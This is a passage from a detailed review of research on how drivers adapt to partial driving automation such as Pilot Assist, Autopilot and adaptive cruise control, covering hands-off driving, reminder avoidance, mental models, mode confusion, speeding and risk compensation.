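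Group C may have changed in the same way as the others, only faster. At the rate it used Pilot Assist in the first two weeks, it would have matched group A's four-week total in about two days. An analysis that divides the month into halves would miss a change in the first few days. Comparing behaviour by hours of use instead of weeks would show whether group C changed that early.

### Reading a large odds ratio

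The most striking number from the Volvo trials concerns group A's hands. In the last two weeks, the odds ratio for having both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist, compared with manual driving, was 17.4 (95% confidence interval 3.44 to 87.9). Drivers had both hands off for 6.2% of their Pilot Assist time and 0.6% of their manual driving. The raw odds ratio is:

(6.2 ÷ 93.8) ÷ (0.6 ÷ 99.4) ≈ 11

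The published figure is higher because it comes from a statistical model that allows for repeated observations of the same driver. Neither number means that drivers had their hands off for most of the trip. Starting from 0.6% in manual driving, the estimate and its interval correspond to these shares of time:

| | Odds ratio | Share of time with both hands off |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | 3.44 | 2% |
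| Estimate | 17.4 | 10% |
| Upper limit | 87.9 | 35% |

An increase is therefore very likely, but its size is almost unknown. The interval is wide because group A used Pilot Assist for only an hour in those two weeks. The 6.2% is about four minutes of that hour, made up of some 20 episodes averaging 11 seconds each.

Large odds ratios are also easy to misreport. IIHS wrote in its correction that drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as at the beginning of the study. In the 2024 analysis, 17.4 comes from the comparison with manual driving, and the odds ratio between the first and second halves of the month is 9.55.

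By contrast, Group B kept at least one hand on the wheel almost all the time, and Group C had both hands off for 1.5% of its Pilot Assist time in the first half and 2.0% in the second, in episodes of about four seconds. Volvo representatives told the researchers they would expect the more insistent reminder to produce shorter episodes.

### What Tesla drivers learned from reminders

Drivers in Group A could take their hands off the wheel for several seconds before getting a warning. Mueller and colleagues studied how 14 drivers new to Autopilot learned such limits over a month with a 2020 Tesla Model 3. Over 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, the cars issued 3,858 attention reminders. Drivers ended 98% of them at the silent first stage. The other 72 escalated to tones, and in 16 of those cases the car slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot.

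| Week | First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | Escalated reminders per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

Drivers were learning the timing of the reminders. The first stage was silent and could last about 15 seconds before a tone sounded, and drivers could cancel it by turning the wheel slightly or flicking a scroll button on it. From the second week, they ended first-stage reminders about 0.4 seconds sooner than in the first week. By the fourth week, they also took their hands off again about a second sooner once the reminder had stopped. But drivers whose hands were off the wheel when a reminder began took about 2.8 seconds to put one back in both the first week and the last.

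In the first week, drivers already had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80% of first-stage reminders, but were not turning it enough for the sensor to register. By the fourth week, they had a hand on the wheel at the start of only 43%. If the reminders that analysts could code are typical, those that began with a hand on the wheel fell from about 210 to 140 per 1,000 miles, while those that began with both hands off rose from about 50 to 190, a much larger increase than the 26% rise in first-stage reminders overall. Drivers had apparently learned how to turn the wheel enough for the sensor to register, and how long they could go without doing so.

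Their attention declined as well. In the fourth week, drivers spent more of the time around first-stage reminders looking down or behind them and doing things unrelated to driving (each up 9 percentage points). The analysis covered only the reminders and the 10 seconds before and after each one, so it does not show how attention changed over whole trips.

Mueller and colleagues nevertheless see evidence that good safeguards can shape behaviour. Drivers avoided the stages they disliked, and escalations per mile fell by 64%. Lockouts also became rarer, but 12 of the 16 involved one driver, so the decline largely reflects that person's behaviour. Three of the four locked-out drivers tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip. Mueller and colleagues think this suggests that slowing the car would not have been enough without the lockout, but also that drivers may not have understood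 the message.

In eight of the nine lockouts that analysts could code, the driver had a hand on the wheel when the first reminder began. Some of these drivers may have thought they were doing what the car required, so not all the lockouts were clear cases of a driver ignoring the rules.

The two findings are compatible because drivers changed the behaviour that the reminders responded to, which was turning the wheel. Autopilot did not use the cabin camera to monitor drivers at the time, so looking at the road did not prevent reminders. During the first stage, drivers looked at the road less (56% of the time, compared with 77% beforehand) because they looked at the message on the central screen. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the institute's president, David Harkey, argues that drivers will treat a nudge of the wheel as paying attention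 if they are taught to.

Mueller and colleagues suggest that reminders should start earlier, escalate faster and adapt to drivers who keep triggering them, but they have not tested these ideas. A reminder that responded to where drivers look might teach them to look up more often, but drivers could also learn its timing.

### The Utah commuters

The Volvo and Tesla trials offer no fair comparison with how drivers would have behaved without automation. Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023) included such a comparison in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* by asking drivers to leave the automation off on one randomly chosen day a week. The 30 participants, the same novices who took the surveys, commuted for six to eight weeks in a Tesla Model 3 or Model S, a Cadillac CT6, a Volvo XC90 or a Nissan Rogue (model years 2017 to 2019).

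The researchers coded the interstate driving from each no-automation day and from one other day that week with similar weather. While recording what the driver was doing, coders covered the part of the screen that showed whether the automation was on, to avoid bias.

Some results resemble those from Boston. Drivers got more system warnings as the weeks passed, and the share of time they spent on visual-manual tasks rose from 5.1% in the first week to 13.9% in the eighth and later weeks. But these tasks increased whether the automation was on or off, and the two trends did not differ reliably. If drivers were doing more of them because they relied on the automation, the increase should have been larger with it on. Drivers used the automation a little over 70% of the time throughout.

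| | Automation on | Manual by choice | No-automation day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual-manual tasks | 11.9% | 8.8% | 10.9% |
| Texting | 4.7% | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| Listening to the radio | 80% | 70% | 74% |

Drivers texted reliably more with the automation on than during stretches they chose to drive manually. Only radio listening was reliably higher with the automation on than on the no-automation day. Cooper and colleagues think drivers switch off the automation and put down their phones when traffic gets difficult. The Volvo trials used stretches that drivers chose to drive manually as their baseline, so their results may exaggerate the effect of Pilot Assist.

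Even the comparison with the no-automation day is slightly uneven, because that day includes difficult stretches where drivers would normally have switched the automation off. Comparing whole days avoids this. On days when drivers were free to use the automation, it was on for 124 of the 161 hours coded, or 77%. Weighting the first two columns by these shares gives 11.2% for visual-manual tasks, compared with 10.9% on no-automation days, and 4.3% for texting, compared with 3.8%.

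The video showed a similar increase in secondary tasks with and without the automation. This challenges the simple explanation that drivers do more secondary tasks because they trust and rely on the automation. Drivers may have been mistaken about the cause, since in the surveys they increasingly agreed that they did more unrelated things when the automation was on.

Cooper and colleagues suggest that people became comfortable doing other things in these cars. The drivers may also have grown used to the cameras. Texting took up 0.4% of the time in the first week and 4.4% in the second, then changed little, which looks more like drivers forgetting they were being filmed than slowly coming to trust the automation. Early caution in front of the cameras could also have contributed to the changes in the Volvo and Tesla trials. It does not easily explain why group B's secondary tasks rose with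 Pilot Assist but not in manual driving, although the Pilot Assist figure depends on those 36 minutes.

A weaker form of the over-reliance account could still be true. A driver who gets used to texting while the car steers may carry the habit over to days when it doesn't, so texting would increase both with and without the automation. To rule this out, researchers would need a second group who drove the same cars for eight weeks without ever using the automation. The Utah sample of 30 drivers is also too small to rule out an increase of three or four percentage points in visual-manual tasks with the automation on.

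The participants commuted alone and knew that the researchers wanted them to use the automation as often as they felt comfortable. Only 12 of them had data from the eighth week. Neither this trial nor the month-long ones can show whether drivers' habits had settled by the end. The 18-month Virginia Tech recordings are better suited to answering that question.

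## Surveys, interviews and training studies of what drivers understand

Drivers' habits change over weeks of use, but they may not learn what the car cannot do. A driver who believes that adaptive cruise control (ACC) will brake for a stopped lorry may watch the road carefully and still react too late. To find such misunderstandings, researchers ask drivers what their car would do, or watch for mistakes about which functions are on.

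### How researchers test a mental model

In *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models*, Carney, Gaspar and colleagues (2022) used a test of 23 questions about ACC. Eight covered what it does, such as holding the set speed when the lane ahead is clear. The other 15 covered its limits, for example that it may not detect a stopped vehicle or a motorcycle riding to one side of the lane.

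Twenty of the questions were true or false, and participants rated their confidence in each answer. In the other three, they described how the car would behave in a pictured situation. On a bend, for example, ACC may lose the car it is following and react to one in the next lane. Someone who guessed every true/false answer and left the rest blank would score about 40% on limits, so a score of 60% is only about 20 points better than guessing.

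Interviews can show why drivers hold a belief. In *Can Drivers Construct Accurate Understanding of Tesla's Autopilot?*, Salehi, Gaspar and colleagues (2025) asked "What does the car do if ...?" and followed up with questions such as "Where did you learn this?" Interviews take longer than questionnaires, so the samples are usually small.

Drivers tend to know more about what these systems do than about their limits. ACC can have difficulty with stationary vehicles, small or off-centre vehicles, and bends. Lane centering depends on visible lane markings, so it can fail where the lines are faded or covered, and it may not steer sharply enough for a tight curve. Both work only within a speed range that varies between models.

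### What owners learned in six months

Carney and colleagues, from the University of Iowa and the AAA Foundation, followed 37 people who had recently bought their first car with ACC. The owners received no training and took the test six times in about six months. These are their average scores:

| | Week 1 | Week 8 | Week 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What ACC does | 89.5% | 87.5% | 87.8% |
| Limits of ACC | 57.5% | 65.6% | 65.9% |
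| Confidence in their answers | 70.6% | 80.2% | 84.1% |

Owners knew the basic functions from the start. Their knowledge of the limits improved by about eight points, nearly all of it in the first eight weeks, and that gain could be due to chance (p = 0.07). After six months they still got about a third of the questions on limits wrong, but they had become much more confident. Ordinary owners may learn even less, because these participants saw the same questions repeatedly and had to report weekly on anything the car did that confused them.

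The team also grouped the owners by their final scores and confidence. The largest group, 12 people, got only 67% of the test right but had an average confidence of 3.6 out of 4. Their scores had fallen by 3.6 points since the first week, while their confidence had risen by 18.5. The two groups with high final scores had improved by 15 and 25 points. Grouping people by their final scores exaggerates such differences, because anyone who happened to do well on the last test appears to have learned. This bias does not affect the overall rise in confidence.

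### Why experience may not teach limits

A driver can learn a limit from experience only by encountering it. If failures occur at random, the chance of seeing none is:

chance of no failure = e^(−miles driven ÷ average miles between failures)

Suppose a driver covers 600 miles a month with the system on. The failure rates in this table are illustrative, not measurements of any car:

| Time with the system | Chance of no failure, one per 1,000 miles | Chance of no failure, one per 10,000 miles |
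|---|---|---|
| 1 month (600 miles) | 55% | 94% |
| 6 months (3,600 miles) | 3% | 70% |
| 1 year (7,200 miles) | Less than 0.1% | 49% |

With the less reliable car, nearly everyone sees a failure within six months, but one failure reveals only one limit. Suppose the car has five limits and the driver encounters each once every 5,000 miles on average, so the overall rate is still one failure per 1,000 miles. After six months, she has a 97% chance of having seen at least one limit but only a 4% chance of having seen all five. A commuter who always takes the same road may see fewer of them, because she could encounter the same faded line every day and never come up behind a stopped vehicle.

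In Beggiato and colleagues' on-road study, drivers did most of their learning in about 115 miles, which is too short a distance to encounter many rare events. They tended to forget system limits they never encountered.

Drivers do not always learn the right lesson from an unexpected event, either. Banks, Eriksson and colleagues, in *Is partially automated driving, a bad idea?*, describe a driver whose Tesla gave a collision warning for a car waiting in a separate turning lane. The driver took over and did not use Autopilot again on that trip. The false alarm made the driver more wary but did not necessarily show the driver what hazards Autopilot would miss.

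Salehi and colleagues interviewed nine drivers about what they believed would happen in situations they had mostly not encountered. The drivers came from the week-long Tesla project that Gaspar and Carney reported in 2019, so their answers describe Autopilot as it was then. All nine already had ACC in their own cars.

Eight of the nine said drivers should not use the system on icy roads, mostly because the car could not detect the lane markings. Only two knew that it would not respond to roundabouts, junctions or red lights. Two said they did not know, and the other five thought it would stop at a red light. Drivers could apparently work out some limits from knowing how the system finds the lane, but highway driving gave them little reason to question what it could do in a city.

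### Descriptions and training

Beggiato and Krems (2013) gave each of 51 people one of three descriptions of ACC. One listed all the potential failures, another left them out, and the third was wrong. Beggiato's dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes when interacting with in-vehicle automation*, reports that the incomplete and wrong mental models became more realistic with experience.

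However, the more drivers had to correct their beliefs about the system, the less they trusted and accepted it. Drivers who were not told about its problems trusted it more at first, but their trust fell steadily as they ran into limitations they had not expected. Beggiato concluded that drivers need information as well as trial and error to build stable trust. A manufacturer that wants customers to keep using ACC therefore has a commercial reason to describe its limits honestly.

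The Iowa team also tested whether better knowledge leads to faster responses. After the six months, 27 of the owners drove a simulator with ACC on. In one event, the vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed a slow motorcycle. The ACC did not detect the motorcycle, so the car accelerated towards its set speed of 70 mph. In another, the vehicle ahead moved aside just before a work zone. In a third, the vehicle ahead drifted towards the shoulder and the ACC stopped responding to it.

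Carney and colleagues compared these owners with two groups from an earlier study of the same events. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, that study recruited 80 drivers. The researchers had used screening and training to create one group with strong mental models and another with weak ones. The owners' test scores fell between the two groups'. Their response times depended on the event:

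| Event | Result |
|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead drifting to one side | Owners and the strong group responded faster than the weak group |
| Slow motorcycle | The strong group responded faster than the owners and the weak group |
| Work zone | The strong group responded faster than the weak group, with no reliable difference between the owners and either |

A short course therefore seems to have taught drivers more than six months of ownership did. But the researchers chose the groups partly by screening, so some members of the strong group may have known more to begin with. The owners had also learned on many different ACC systems, not the one in the simulator. Test scores were related to response times only when the team combined all three groups, and not among the 27 owners alone, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the link.

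Training can also expose drivers to system failures. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality of Exposure* (2023) describes an experiment that varied the number and type of unusual ACC events drivers experienced. Drivers who encountered both rare and routine events understood the system better than those who encountered only routine ones, according to ITS Digest's *Exposure to Edge-Cases Helps Drivers Use ADAS*. In a study of 26 people, Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues found that drivers' mental models of ACC became more accurate after they experienced a critical failure. On a simulator or test track, drivers can experience in an afternoon failures that might take years to encounter on the road.

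Knowing about a limit does not guarantee that a driver will act on it. Researchers had told the drivers in the Volvo test-track experiment that the car would not avoid objects in its lane, but nearly all of those who crashed still expected it to. These drivers might have answered a test question about the limit correctly and still waited for the car to steer, so a training study that ends with a questionnaire would not detect the problem.

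### Believing the car is steering when it is not

A driver may know exactly what lane centering does and still be wrong about whether it is on, so mode confusion is a different problem from not knowing the system's limits.

The most direct evidence comes from Banks and colleagues, who filmed 12 people driving a Tesla Model S for about 40 minutes each on public roads in England. The car ran version 7 of Autopilot, which is now long out of date. Four of the drivers made a total of five mode errors, each time thinking Autopilot was on when it was off.

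In some cases, Autopilot had never switched on. One driver operated the control stalk and let go of the wheel while the instrument panel still showed manual mode, then noticed the mistake and took hold again. A clear sound or vibration when the steering switches on could help prevent this error, because drivers would learn to wait for it before letting go.

In other cases, Autopilot had been on and the driver did not notice it switch off. One driver was testing whether the car would take an exit by itself, with hands hovering near the wheel. A slight touch of the wheel switched Autopilot off, but the driver's hands kept hovering. When the car did not take the exit, the driver took the wheel and told the researchers, "Don't worry, I had a handle on it". This kind of error is harder to catch because the driver has no reason to check the display.

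Twelve drivers are too few to show how common these errors are. The researchers also prompted participants to switch between manual and automated driving, which gave participants more chances to make a mistake than an ordinary commute would. But a safety driver in the passenger seat helped them keep track of the display, so people driving alone might take longer to notice a mistake.

Experience does not necessarily prevent the problem. Endsley (2017), the engineer who developed the three-level model of situation awareness, recorded her experience of driving a Tesla Model S for six months and reported mode confusion and unexpected interactions between modes. This is one driver's account, but she knew the research on automation better than almost any other owner. Banks and colleagues suggest that software updates were partly responsible because they subtly changed how the system worked.

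In the IIHS survey of 1,260 owners, most Tesla and General Motors drivers thought lane centering stayed on while they steered, but it switched off. The opposite error, believing the system is off when it is on, can also cause trouble because the wheel may move unexpectedly.

### Confusing hands-free and hands-on systems

Drivers can also know that the system is on but misunderstand what it requires of them. Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, give the detailed results of the same IIHS survey, which ran from August 2023 to March 2024:

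| | Tesla | General Motors | Ford | Nissan/Infiniti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker allows hands-free driving on some roads | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Owners who thought the system let them drive hands-free for 30 seconds or longer | 45% | 34% | 47% | 38% |
| Owners who said they never drove hands-free with it | 19% | 25% | 22% | 33% |

Owners' beliefs about hands-free driving had little to do with the design of their cars. Tesla owners were almost as likely as Ford owners to think that long hands-free driving was possible, although of the two, only Ford allowed it. Meanwhile, 59% of General Motors owners and 46% of Ford owners wrongly thought that their systems were not meant for extended hands-free use.

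The word "let" may account for some of these answers. A Tesla owner who has driven for half a minute without touching the wheel could reasonably say that the car lets her, even if she knows the manual forbids it. The two mistakes also differ in their consequences, since a driver who holds the wheel unnecessarily loses some convenience, while one who wrongly lets go will take longer to correct a steering error.

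A car that offers both Level 2 and Level 3 is more likely to confuse drivers, because they must watch the road in one mode but not in the other. In *Mind Over Matter*, Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025) used a hidden driver to simulate such a car on a highway near Gothenburg in September 2022. Sixteen people drove it for about 45 minutes while thinking aloud, then gave interviews. They used a different display for each half of the route, one of which was a redesign meant to make the driver's responsibilities clearer.

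Drivers confused the modes and made other errors with both displays. Novakazi and colleagues concluded that much of the misuse came from beliefs drivers already held, which a better display alone could not fix. The errors with both displays are consistent with that, but a third design might still have worked better. All the participants already drove cars with ACC, so they may have assumed the new systems worked like their own.

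### Regular users who treat the car as self-driving

The most widely quoted figures on drivers' understanding come from an IIHS survey of 604 regular users in 2021. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024), in *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, report these results:

| | Super Cruise | Autopilot | ProPILOT Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable letting the car drive itself without watching the road | 53% | 42% | 12% |
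| Thought texting was safe with the system on | 60% | 32% | 14% |
| Thought texting was safe with the system off | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Had intervened suddenly after the car did something unexpected | 25% | 48% | 23% |

The question in the first row was whether drivers had ever felt comfortable doing this. The 53% of Super Cruise users who said yes did not necessarily stop watching habitually, or at all, and Super Cruise has a camera that checks where the driver is looking. Most of the drivers who said yes were thinking of motorways in free-flowing traffic, although 43% of the Autopilot users among them included slow local roads.

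Having to intervene suddenly did not reliably make drivers cautious. Autopilot users were twice as likely as ProPILOT Assist users to have done so, but more than three times as likely to feel comfortable letting the car drive itself. The Autopilot users had generally owned their cars for longer, which gave them more time to encounter problems and to get used to the system.

Some users also misunderstood why the system had switched off. About 40% of Super Cruise and Autopilot users said it had at some point shut off and refused to restart. Mueller and colleagues had meant to ask about lockouts for inattention, but 20 people described something else, such as bad weather. Seven of them described the system's normal response to their own steering or pedal use. Drivers who make this mistake may think the shutoff was a penalty for taking control.

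IIHS researchers think both design and marketing contributed to the differences between brands. Automotive Fleet's *Partial Automation Prompts Multitasking in Early Adopters* (2022) notes that television advertisements for Super Cruise showed drivers clapping along to a song. But the owners also differed. Super Cruise users were older and Autopilot users younger, and the share who answered by phone instead of online was 90% for Super Cruise, 50% for ProPILOT Assist and 33% for Autopilot. People may answer differently by phone than online, so the survey cannot show how much of the gap is due to the system.

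### How far to trust what drivers report

Owners' answers are sometimes inconsistent. In the 2021 survey, 21% of Super Cruise users said they used phone apps at least sometimes with the system on, and 5% said they did so with it off. At least 16% must therefore have used apps more often with it on, but only 8% said so when asked directly. About 6% of Autopilot users said they slept at least sometimes while driving without the system. A few may have meant nodding off, but others probably answered carelessly. Errors of that size could distort the figures for rare behaviour, but they could not explain the 42% who felt comfortable not watching the road.

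Self-selection is a larger problem. Mueller and colleagues excluded 256 people who never or almost never used their systems, many of whom may have learned not to trust them. The survey results therefore describe the beliefs of continuing users rather than those of everyone who tries the technology.

How participants are recruited can also affect survey results. In 2021, 61% of the Super Cruise users were 55 or older. In the later survey, conducted entirely online, the General Motors owners had an average age of 39. The company had extended Super Cruise to more models by then, but such a large change probably also reflects who joins online survey panels. An apparent shift in beliefs between the two surveys could therefore come from differences between the samples.

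Newer software also changes which answers are correct. Salehi and colleagues counted drivers as correct if they said Autopilot would not respond to a red light, but that answer would be wrong for Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The 17 users interviewed for *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) have to learn the system's limits on city streets as well as motorways, and an update can remove one limit or introduce another. Several of them use the system for nearly all their driving, so they gain experience quickly, but some of what they learn may no longer apply after an update.

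## Evidence on speeding, following distance and risk compensation

Drivers who know exactly what their car can do may still use it to drive faster, further or when they are tired. These changes are all behavioural adaptation, whatever their cause. Risk compensation is the narrower claim that people respond to a safety gain with riskier behaviour that offsets part of it. A driver who sets a higher speed because lane centering makes her feel secure is compensating. If she answers a message because her hands are free, she is adapting but not necessarily compensating, since she may feel no safer than before.

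The difference matters to designers because if drivers take more risks when they feel safer, any protection they notice could lose part of its benefit, even emergency braking that leaves all the normal driving to them. If drivers are only using spare attention, the problem is limited to systems that take over some of the driving.

### Risk homeostasis

In *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis*, Wilde (1982) made the much stronger claim that a population's accident rate ultimately depends only on the level of risk its members are willing to accept. This target level of risk reflects what people expect to gain and lose by taking risks. When a safety measure lowers the risk they perceive, they behave less cautiously until the perceived risk returns to the target, much as a thermostat restores the temperature of a room. On this view, a safer car has no lasting effect on the accident rate unless the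 target also falls.

Risk compensation need not be complete, and homeostasis is only one proposed psychological explanation for it. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, a study of behaviour during the Covid-19 pandemic, treats compensation as a pattern of behaviour in which one action lowers the chance of harm and leads to another that raises it. The study found that people came closer to someone in a mask, but the compensation was at best partial.

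Wilde's evidence for risk homeostasis includes countries that switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*, a debate between Wilde, Robertson and Pless, includes the argument for the theory that accidents fell temporarily because drivers were more cautious until they found the roads less dangerous than they had feared. This suggests that drivers adjust to perceived danger. It is weaker evidence that they maintain a fixed target level of risk, because people also concentrate less once a new task becomes familiar.

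In *Risk homeostasis and the purpose of safety regulation*, Adams considers risk homeostasis theory plausible but untestable, because nobody can measure a target level of risk and no single index covers all accident losses. If accidents fall after a safety measure, a defender of the theory can always say the target fell too. Adams still thinks people often underestimate risk compensation.

Crashes, like dangerous system errors, are too rare for drivers to judge their true risk from experience. Drivers might respond to a car that feels steadier by taking more risks, but how safe a car feels may not match how safe it is, so there is no reason to expect the added risk to cancel the safety benefit exactly.

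Seat belts are a useful test of risk compensation because they protect drivers without freeing any attention. Researchers observed drivers in Newfoundland and Nova Scotia before and after Newfoundland made belts compulsory, and found no evidence that Newfoundland drivers compensated by going faster or following more closely.

### Speed

Monfort, Reagan and colleagues (2022), in *Speeding behavior while using adaptive cruise control and lane centering*, used MIT's recordings of 40 Boston drivers. Each had borrowed a 2016 Range Rover Evoque with adaptive cruise control (ACC) or a 2017 Volvo S90 with both ACC and lane centering for about four weeks. The analysis covered free-flowing traffic, where drivers could choose their speed. The average amounts over the limit come from Monfort and colleagues' 2021 report of the same study:

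| | Manual | ACC | ACC and lane centering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of speeding | 77% | 95% | 96% |
| Average amount over the limit when speeding | 6.1 mph | 7.0 mph | 7.1 mph |

Lane centering added almost nothing to the effect of ACC. If drivers had sped up because automated steering made them feel safer or left them with less to do, they should have gone noticeably faster with both functions on. A simpler explanation is that ACC holds whatever speed the driver chose, and many choose one above the limit, whereas a manual driver drifts above and below it. IIHS's *Adaptive cruise control spurs drivers to speed* (2021) adds that both cars let drivers change the set speed in 5 mph steps at the touch of a button.

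The increase was largest where the limit was 55 mph. Speeders there averaged about 8 mph over the limit, and they drove a little more than 1 mph faster with the systems on than in manual driving. IIHS estimated that this extra 1 mph raises the risk of a fatal crash by about 10%. The widely used power model, in which fatal crashes rise with the fourth power of average speed, gives a smaller increase of about 6.5% for going from 63 to 64 mph. Neither calculation accounts for the longer gaps and earlier braking that ACC may provide.

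Automation also seems to change how drivers speed, and those using ACC may speed for longer without reaching the highest speeds. MIT researchers studied 15 drivers of the Volvo and counted only periods spent at least 5 mph over the limit. Long periods of speeding were more common with automation, but the average speed during them was 1.7 mph lower than in manual driving. Shorter bursts well above the limit were more common in manual driving.

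Drivers' choice of when to use the system distorts comparisons of speed, as it does comparisons of phone use. In euroFOT, a large European field test, cars on urban roads averaged 59 km/h with ACC active and 37 km/h with it inactive during the months when it was available (Kessler, Etemad and colleagues, 2012, *Final Report*). ACC cannot plausibly make people drive that much faster in towns, so they must have switched it on mainly where traffic was already moving quickly.

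The euroFOT researchers also compared all driving before and after drivers gained access to the system. Average speed on motorways and urban roads was less than 0.4% lower afterwards. This doesn't contradict the Boston result, because the euroFOT drivers had ACC with a collision warning but no lane centering, and average speed is a different measure from speeding. But it suggests that comparing driving with ACC on and off overstates ACC's effect on speed.

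At euroFOT's French site, 35 drivers had both ordinary cruise control and a speed limiter, which stops the car from exceeding a speed the driver has set. Speeding rose strongly with cruise control on and halved with the limiter on. Kessler and colleagues suggest that cruise control users may have gone faster in light traffic to keep their risk at an acceptable level, but they had no congestion measurements to check this. Or the drivers may have used cruise control on open roads and the limiter where they expected speed cameras.

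### Following distance and braking

For ACC itself, euroFOT followed 174 car drivers for at least three months without the system and three months with it. On motorways, the average time headway was 16% longer with ACC and the collision warning. Very short headways and harsh braking also became less frequent:

| Change with ACC and collision warning | Motorways | Rural roads | Urban roads |
|---|---|---|---|
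| Headways under 0.5 seconds | −73% | −81% | −63% |
| Harsh braking | −67% | −45% | −32% |

Comparisons with only one function active indicated that most of the benefit came from ACC. Its shortest setting was never below the legal minimum gap, which drivers do not always keep when they control the distance themselves. The longer headways therefore mainly reflect how engineers had set up the cars. They are poor evidence against risk compensation, because drivers might have compensated by following more closely, but they had handed control of following distance to ACC.

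Easy traffic probably also explains some of the improvement. At the French site, very short headways and hard braking were only a third as common with ordinary cruise control on, even though that system cannot detect the vehicle ahead. This problem affected the ACC analysis less because it concentrated on cars following another vehicle.

The evidence from other measures is less certain. Incidents that the researchers identified from the car's movements fell by more than 80% on motorways. Those they confirmed on video fell by about 30%, which could be due to chance. Some experiments from the 1990s had found the opposite effect on headway. Hoedemaeker and Brookhuis (1998), for example, reported higher speeds, harder braking and smaller minimum headways with ACC.

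Evidence from Level 2 cars points towards longer gaps but more speeding. *Do adaptive cruise control and lane keeping systems make the longitudinal vehicle control safer?*, a naturalistic study, found that speeding became more likely, and time gaps shorter than one second less likely, as time passed after drivers activated the systems. Short gaps were also rarer in one make of car than in the other, perhaps because their adaptive cruise control settings differed.

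A longer gap gives the driver more time to react, but inattention can use up that time. If the headway grows by 16% from 1.5 seconds, the driver gains 0.24 seconds. Among the car owners in the Virginia Tech comparison, the average longest glance off the road was 0.41 seconds longer with the systems on. If the driver looked away at the wrong moment, those extra 0.41 seconds would more than cancel the gain.

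### An early experiment on ACC and attention

Rudin-Brown and Parker (2004) tested adaptation on a track, where they controlled when each driver had ACC. Eighteen experienced drivers followed another vehicle under three conditions, in varying order. In one condition, the drivers kept their own distance, which averaged 2 seconds. In the other two, ACC kept a gap of 1.4 or 2.4 seconds. Drivers also searched for items in a secondary task and responded to signals that stood in for hazards.

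With ACC, drivers found more items per minute but responded to the hazard signals more slowly. They also held their lane position less steadily, although they were still steering themselves. The researchers assigned the conditions, so these results cannot be due to drivers choosing to use ACC in easy traffic. Reagan and colleagues cite the experiment as part of the evidence that ACC makes drivers less ready for hazards it cannot handle.

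All the drivers said they relied on ACC to keep a safe distance. Their trust rose after they had used it and did not fall after a simulated failure. This fits risk compensation and freed attention equally well. A driver who no longer has to judge the gap has more time for the search task and may become absorbed in it without deciding to accept more risk. Because the researchers assigned the task, the experiment cannot show whether drivers would have started one on their own.

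### How much, when and where people drive

Drivers can also adapt to partial automation by driving more. In a survey of 630 Tesla owners, those with Autopilot drove an average of 4,888 more miles a year than similar owners without it, according to press coverage quoted in Legally Sociable's *If automated vehicles lead to more miles driven* (2021). The analysis accounted for income, commute and type of community. The difference would be an increase of about 40% for someone who would otherwise drive 12,000 miles a year.

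Autopilot is unlikely to account for all of such a large difference. UC Davis' *How Partially Automated Vehicles Could Lead to More Driving* points out that people who already drive a lot may be more likely to buy these cars or become more comfortable with Autopilot because they drive so much. McCahill (2022), in *Partially automated vehicles increase VMT*, describes a University of Texas study that controlled more fully for people's natural tendencies and still linked partial automation to higher mileage.

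Some drivers report travelling more. *A Quantitative Investigation into the Impact of Partially Automated Vehicles* surveyed 940 users in California, and 36% of the 628 with Autopilot said they made more long-distance trips. In separate interviews with 36 Autopilot users, drivers said that comfort and lower stress made them more willing to drive, including in congestion, but they also cited the low running costs of an electric car. By contrast, euroFOT drivers reported no change in how much they travelled or which roads they chose. Their cars did not steer themselves, and a few months may be too short for people to change where they holiday or work.

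There is less evidence on whether drivers set out when they are too tired. Kessler and colleagues found no increase in drowsy driving with ACC and the collision warning. At euroFOT's Italian site, however, 94% of drivers in one survey and 88% in a later one said lane departure warnings would help if they fell asleep. A driver who believes this might start a late drive she would otherwise have postponed. Comparing drowsiness with the system on and off cannot detect this, because the trip might not have happened without the system.

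Some adaptation is protective. In the trial by Cooper and colleagues, Utah commuters used Level 2 less on demanding roads. In euroFOT, drivers with ACC and the collision warning were three times as likely to do visual secondary tasks in normal driving, but no more likely to do them during incidents. They also tended to enter destinations into the navigation system while stopped or moving very slowly. When they did this at higher speeds on rural and urban roads, they slowed down or left more room ahead. These drivers were managing their exposure to risk, which works only for dangers they can anticipate.

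### Working out the net effect

A system can make each mile safer without reducing the number of crashes:

expected crashes = crashes per mile × miles driven

Suppose Level 2 lowers a driver's crash risk per mile by 10% and she then drives 12% more. Her expected number of crashes is 0.90 × 1.12 = 1.008 times what it was, so there is no gain. The increase in mileage that exactly cancels a reduction in risk is:

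break-even increase = 1 ÷ (1 − reduction) − 1

| Reduction in crash risk per mile | Increase in mileage that cancels it |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 11.1% |
| 20% | 25.0% |

For a driver who covers 12,000 miles a year, 12% is 1,440 miles, less than a third of the difference in the Tesla survey. But the added risk depends on the type of road. If all the extra miles are on motorways with half her usual crash risk per mile, her total crash risk is 0.90 × (1 + 0.12 × 0.5) = 0.954 of what it was, a reduction of about 5%. She presumably also gets some benefit from the extra trips.

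If the 10% reduction comes from a simulation in which drivers keep to their old speeds, a penalty for speeding should be subtracted from it. If it comes from crash records, it already includes the effect of any extra speed, and subtracting a penalty would count that effect twice.

A result close to 1 would not prove Wilde right either. The driver in the example travels more because driving has become less tiring, and she may never have thought about her crash risk.

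### Perceived safety or freed attention

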